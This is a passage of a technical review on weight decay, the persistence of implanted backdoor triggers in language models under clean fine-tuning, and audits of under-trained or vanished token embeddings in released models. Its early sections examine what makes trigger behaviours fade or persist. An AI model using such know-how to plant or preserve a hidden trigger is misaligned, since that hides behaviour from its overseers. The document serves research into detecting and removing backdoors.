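| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

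*Success rate after clean fine-tuning.*

If the optimizer was AdamW, a learning rate of 0.00001 with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 gives the same decay per step as 0.0001 with 0.01. The success rates were 99% and 69%, so the larger gradient updates at the higher learning rate probably caused the difference. At the highest learning rate, most of the response disappeared even without weight decay. But the bottom row does not change steadily with the coefficient, which suggests that runs vary a lot. A proper test would need several random seeds per setting and should record the probability of the implanted output, because the success rate can stay near 100% even when the behavior has become much weaker.

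Even this design would not completely separate the effects of weight decay and interference. Weight decay also shrinks the active weights, and in a network with normalization layers, a gradient update of a given size changes behavior more when the weights are smaller. Interference may therefore have caused some of the loss of implanted behavior that disappears when weight decay is turned off.

### Implanted branches and branches that arise by themselves

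An implanted branch may be unusually strong, because researchers usually train it until the success rate is close to 100%. Under the decay law, doubling a branch's strength extends how long it lasts by only one half-life, about 8,700 steps for a two-layer branch at the pretraining settings. A branch that barely determines the output could fail much sooner.

An implanted branch may also be unusually isolated from the network's other behavior. In image models, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found a direction in weight space that governs the triggered behavior separately from the normal task. Subtracting an estimate of this direction removed the behavior without harming the model's other abilities. If clean outputs do not depend on the direction at all, it is frozen, and clean data cause no interference along it.

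A branch that arises by itself need not be as separate from the rest of the network as an implanted one. If it shares many weights with the rest, new examples may damage it faster than they would an implanted branch. Those examples may also preserve it, because other tasks use the same features. For example, with the Pythia trigger, any German text in the clean data would maintain the model's ability to write German, but nothing in the data would maintain the link from the trigger phrase to German.

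The timing of the examples also affects how well a model retains what it learns from them. Souly and colleagues implanted their Pythia triggers within a few hundred steps at most, whereas a condition in ordinary data may recur for much of a training run before it disappears. Bordt and colleagues found that a model retained benchmark questions best when their repetitions were spread evenly over training, even compared with clustering them near the end. A conditional behavior learned slowly from scattered examples could therefore outlast one that researchers implanted in a short burst, even if both had the same success rate when the condition disappeared.

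## Audits of released language models: tokens that training never used

Researchers who implant a trigger know which condition the clean training data lack. With a released language model, they usually have to guess, but unused tokens are an exception. A language model reads text as tokens from a vocabulary that developers fix before training, and some of those tokens never occur in the training text. Anyone with the model's weights can check how training affected them.

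Unused tokens exist because a separate program, the tokenizer, builds the vocabulary, often from a smaller or different collection of text than the model's training text. The usual method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbors into a new token, while keeping the pieces. A fragment of a username can therefore stay in the vocabulary even if it never occurs alone. One document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several long tokens of StarCoder2, a code-writing model, to a single file that illustrates the maximum length of Java variable names.

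### Two rows for each token

A language model represents each token with an input embedding, which the first layer looks up, and an output embedding, which the last layer uses to score the token as a possible next token. Each embedding is a row of numbers in a table. The score is the dot product of the output embedding and φ, the final vector the network computes from the text so far, and softmax turns the scores of all tokens into probabilities. Models with untied embeddings keep the input and output embeddings in separate tables, while models with tied embeddings use one table for both.

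If a token never occurs, its input row receives a gradient of exactly zero at every step, like the weight of an input that is always 0. Its output row does receive gradients, because the softmax includes every token at every prediction. If the model gives the absent token probability p, the gradient for its output row is p·φ, averaged over the predictions in the batch. Training therefore keeps pushing the row away from the typical φ, which lowers the token's score.

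Two absent tokens get nearly the same push, since φ is the same for both and both probabilities are close to zero. Almost nothing but weight decay changes the difference between their rows. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved that under gradient descent with an L2 penalty of coefficient λ, this difference shrinks at every step in which

r²·p < λ

where r is the largest possible size of φ and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example. Layer normalization keeps r bounded. If φ has 1,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, r² is about 1,000, so for λ = 0.1 the condition holds once p is below 0.0001. Even a model that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would meet it.

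The proof doesn't cover AdamW, so Lazić and colleagues used it to train small Transformers with tied embeddings on logic problems, keeping 100 tokens out of the training data. The unembedding rows of these absent tokens ended up much more alike than the rows of the other tokens. This happened even without weight decay, and the effect was stronger with layer normalization before the output. In a tied model these rows are also the input embeddings, so the network can hardly tell one absent token from another. If a prompt uses two of them as variable names, as in "if U1 then U2", the network receives nearly the same input for both.

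Gemma 3, a family of tied models from Google, has 99 tokens that its developers left unused for others to assign. Lazić and colleagues found that the embedding rows for these tokens had collapsed in the same way and were a poor starting point for fine-tuning. In their logic experiments, models could reason with unseen symbols after the researchers added a component that copies tokens from the input, varied the training symbols more, and either froze the embeddings or reset them periodically.

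### Finding tokens that training barely used

Land and Bartolo used these two effects to search for under-trained tokens, those absent or nearly absent from the training data. For untied models, they ranked tokens by the size of their input rows, expecting weight decay to have shrunk the rows of unused tokens. For tied models, they averaged the rows of a few tokens that were almost certainly unused, then ranked all other tokens by how closely their rows pointed in the same direction as that average.

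They then prompted the model to repeat each token in the top 2% of each ranking. Ordinary tokens get a high probability in such prompts, so they counted a candidate as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt.

The developers of the open model OLMo v1.7 7B supplied counts of how often each token occurred in the first pass through the training data, which allowed a direct check of the rankings. The rankings followed the counts closely over ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 testable tokens. Of the 191 that failed, 175 were already among the 993 top candidates.

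| Model | Origin of the vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX, other training data | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2, other training data | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from an OpenAI vocabulary | 556 | 0.43% |
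| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from the same OpenAI vocabulary | 2,450 | 1.6% |

*Under-trained tokens among the top 2% of candidates, from Land and Bartolo; shares calculated from their counts.*

The share was typically between 0.1% and 1%. It depended heavily on whether the vocabulary came from text like the model's training data, as the two pairs at the top of the table suggest. How the vocabulary is built matters too. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) trained two tied models with a billion weights each and added dummy tokens that never occurred in training as a reference. Far fewer real tokens resembled the dummies when the last tenth of the vocabulary consisted of common multi-word phrases instead of more word pieces.

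When Land and Bartolo asked OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o to repeat under-trained tokens, the models often produced something else and then could not distinguish it from the original, or began repeating themselves. In the GPT-4o family, which has a different vocabulary, one Chinese character appeared to make the model end its answer.

A model may fail to repeat a token for two reasons, however. The token's input row may carry no information about which token it is, or training may have pushed its output row so far down that the model can't produce a token it recognizes. Training can include a token as input but not as output, or the reverse. Jamba v0.1, a model from AI21, is an example of the second cause. Its start-of-text marker clearly occurred in the training input, yet the model never gave it a probability above about 10⁻⁸ as output.

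### An audit of 291 repositories

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, examined only the input rows, but in many more models. They searched 291 repositories, which included the most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, along with major base models and a targeted list of recurrent ones. They looked for input rows with a size (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) below 10⁻⁶. Ordinary rows have sizes near 1.

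Some rows belong to no usable token, for example because developers padded the table to a round number of rows. Liu and colleagues therefore converted each near-zero token to text and back, alone and inside eight short phrases, and counted it only if the same token came back. They call such tokens reachable.

| Embeddings and architecture | Repositories | With reachable near-zero rows |
|---|---|---|
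| Tied, all architectures | 101 | 0 |
| Untied Transformers | 152 | 47 (31%) |
| Untied gated and hybrid models | 38 | 20 (53%) |

The affected tokens include pieces of Telugu and Basque words, Mongolian words in Cyrillic script, fragments of program code, and the tags that mark a user's turn in a chat. The percentages don't describe independent training runs, because the list includes several fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which inherit their rows from the original models. None of the tied models has near-zero rows. This is stronger evidence, and the mechanism predicts it because the output gradients keep a shared row at normal size.

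Many untied models also have no rows near zero, and their training settings may explain this in some cases. The audit found none in GPT-NeoX or its smaller relatives, Pythia, although Land and Bartolo confirmed under-trained tokens in both. The code that trained these models applies weight decay only to weights that a batch uses, so an absent token's row never shrinks. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, and its unused rows stayed away from zero. Version 1.7 applied weight decay to the embeddings, and the unused rows fell to nearly zero.

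### Checking the decay law on a released model

OLMoE-1B-7B is an open Transformer whose developers published its training data and settings, so Liu and colleagues could compare its rows with the decay law from the section on weight decay. They found that 251 of its input rows were near zero. None of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did occur had a row of size 0.11 to 0.60.

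The peak learning rate was 0.0004 and the decay coefficient 0.1, as in the earlier pretraining example. Over roughly 1.22 million steps with a falling learning rate, the products of learning rate and coefficient add up to 26 or 27, so a row that started at size 1 should end between e⁻²⁷ and e⁻²⁶, or about 2 to 5 × 10⁻¹². In the released model, 250 of the 251 rows have sizes between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹².

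The small differences in size between the rows also fit this explanation. Decay multiplies every idle row by the same factor, so the relative spread of their sizes should stay the same as at random initialization. Liu and colleagues measured a relative spread of 1.59%, close to the 1.56% expected for random starting rows of this width. The one remaining row has a size of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. A single occurrence of its token partway through training could explain that, since the update would have enlarged the row before decay resumed.

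The sample covers less than 0.01% of the 5.13 trillion tokens that OLMoE processed, so it can't prove on its own that the tokens never occurred. The row sizes are better evidence, because 250 rows would be very unlikely to end up so close in size if training had updated some of them.

Liu and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly by training four small models with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 500 of which they kept out of the data. The models covered the four combinations of tied or untied embeddings, with or without weight decay on them. In the untied model with decay, the 500 input rows matched the law to five significant digits, while their output rows kept a normal size. In the other three models, all 500 rows stayed at normal size. Training lasted only 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.003, over which decay shrinks an idle row to about 41% of its starting size. The test confirms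 the law and the effect of tying, but only the released models show the law's effect after a million steps.

### What happens when the token finally appears

When a token's embedding row has shrunk to nearly zero, the network receives almost no input at that token's position. Normalization can't restore the input, because the small constant in its denominator limits how much it can scale up the row. The network's behavior then depends on how its architecture brings in the rest of the text.

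When a token's vector is almost zero in a Transformer, its attention scores are all nearly equal, but attention still averages vectors of normal size from earlier positions. After one layer, the token's position holds ordinary values taken from the context. The network then continues as if the token were blank, much as image classifiers revert toward a constant output when little of the input's signal gets through. If the token comes first in the text, it has no context to draw on unless the model puts a start marker in front.

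Gated recurrent models such as Mamba summarize earlier text in a state that they update with each token. Many of them read the state by multiplying it by a gate computed from the current token, and the gate function is usually 0 when its input is 0. If a token's embedding row has vanished, the gate therefore also blocks the earlier text, and the vector at that position stays close to zero in layer after layer. In each of these layers, normalization divides by the smallest value it allows, typically 0.001, which multiplies the gradient by up to 1,000. These factors compound over many layers.

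Liu and colleagues measured this by shrinking one input row to a size of 10⁻³⁰, placing it at a position after the first, and recording the largest entry of its gradient.

| Model | How earlier text reaches the token's position | Largest gradient entry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention | Below 100 |
| RWKV-4 1.5B | The previous token's vector, mixed in directly | 8.5 |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | A short filter over the last four tokens | 88 |
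| Falcon-H1 1.5B | Attention and a gated state, side by side | About 3.5 million |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | A state behind a gate that closes at zero | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| xLSTM 7B | A state read by a query that vanishes at zero | 1.0 × 10³² |

RWKV-4 and Kimi-Linear are not ordinary Transformers, yet their gradients stay small because they still pass on some information from the earlier text when the current vector is zero. An intervention on Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a hybrid model from Nvidia, supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues set the first layer's gate to its value for the word "the" and changed nothing else, and the largest gradient entry fell from 2 × 10³⁵ to 6.7.

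Such a model fails numerically when someone trains it further on text that contains the token, not when people merely use it. To limit the size of each update, training programs commonly add up the squares of all gradient entries, and in the usual 32-bit format the square of anything above 1.84 × 10¹⁹ becomes infinity. The program then divides the size limit by infinity, gets 0, and multiplies every gradient in the batch by 0 without an error message.

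When Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, 62 vanished tokens (0.047% of the vocabulary) wiped out the batch's gradients in about 20% of the steps. The embedding rows of these tokens got no update either, so they caused the same failure the next time they appeared. With a separate size limit for the embedding table's gradients, each row recovered the first time it appeared, and perplexity on Telugu test sentences (a measure of prediction error) was 13.04 instead of 13.44 after 1,000 steps.

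In both Llama 3.1 8B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, weight decay has shrunk some token embeddings almost to zero, and the training data supplied no information about those tokens. The architecture determines whether a network that reads such a token falls back on the context or loses access to it.

### Rare tokens and the choice to exempt embeddings

Weight decay also affects tokens that occur only a few times. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained Transformers with 270 million to 3 billion weights on film reviews, using decay coefficients from 0 to 2. As the coefficient rose from 0 to 1, the average training loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068, and the average that counts each vocabulary token equally rose from 0.066 to 0.163. The loss rose most for tokens that occurred as the next token only one to three times, and hardly changed for the most common tokens.

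The decay of idle rows can't explain all of this, because at the learning rate used, an idle weight would keep about 78% of its size over the whole run even with a weight decay coefficient of 1. Decay also shrinks the shared weights that a network needs to make an unusual prediction, and a rare token produces few gradients to rebuild them. The reported losses were measured on a small training set that the models had nearly memorized, so the size of the effect in full pretraining is uncertain.

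Developers disagree about whether to apply weight decay to embeddings. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 report, describes turning it off because it made the embeddings very small overall, which enlarges the gradients in early layers. A comparable run with decay had more sudden jumps during training, with a spike score of 0.16 against 0.092. Experiments in *Spike No More* (2023) had already linked small initial embeddings to such jumps, and scaling the embeddings up prevented them. The OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models in Liu and colleagues' audit have untied embeddings and no reachable near-zero rows.

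*OLMoE* (2024) compared both settings and found little difference in performance. Decay did slightly better, so the developers kept it for all weights. A test of average performance could hardly have detected the 251 vanished rows, because tokens missing from trillions of words of training text are also rare in test questions.

Exempting the embeddings prevents the gradient problem but doesn't give an absent token a meaning.

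| Embeddings | An absent token's input row after long training | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Untied, with weight decay | Nearly zero | Almost nothing |
| Untied, without weight decay | Its random starting value | An arbitrary vector, different for each token |
| Tied | Normal size, close to other absent tokens' rows | Nearly the same vector for every absent token |

### From a single row to a learned behavior

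An unused token's row in the input embedding matrix is about the clearest example of unused weights in a real network, because only that token uses the row. The weights behind a learned behavior are mostly shared with other behaviors, which is probably why fine-tuning removed the implanted trigger in Llama 3.1 8B much faster than weight decay could have.

Decay in these audits also erased only random starting values, so the OLMoE match confirms how fast idle weights shrink but doesn't show a network losing something it had learned. If a token were common early in training and then disappeared, its input row should shrink at the same speed once the optimizer's momentum had run out, but neither audit followed such a token. Its output row would change differently, because the softmax would keep pushing the token's score down.

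Auditors can find an unused token by measuring every row in the embedding table. This method can't find an unseen condition made of ordinary tokens, such as a future date or two familiar instructions that never occurred together, because each of those tokens receives regular gradients from other text, so its row doesn't vanish.
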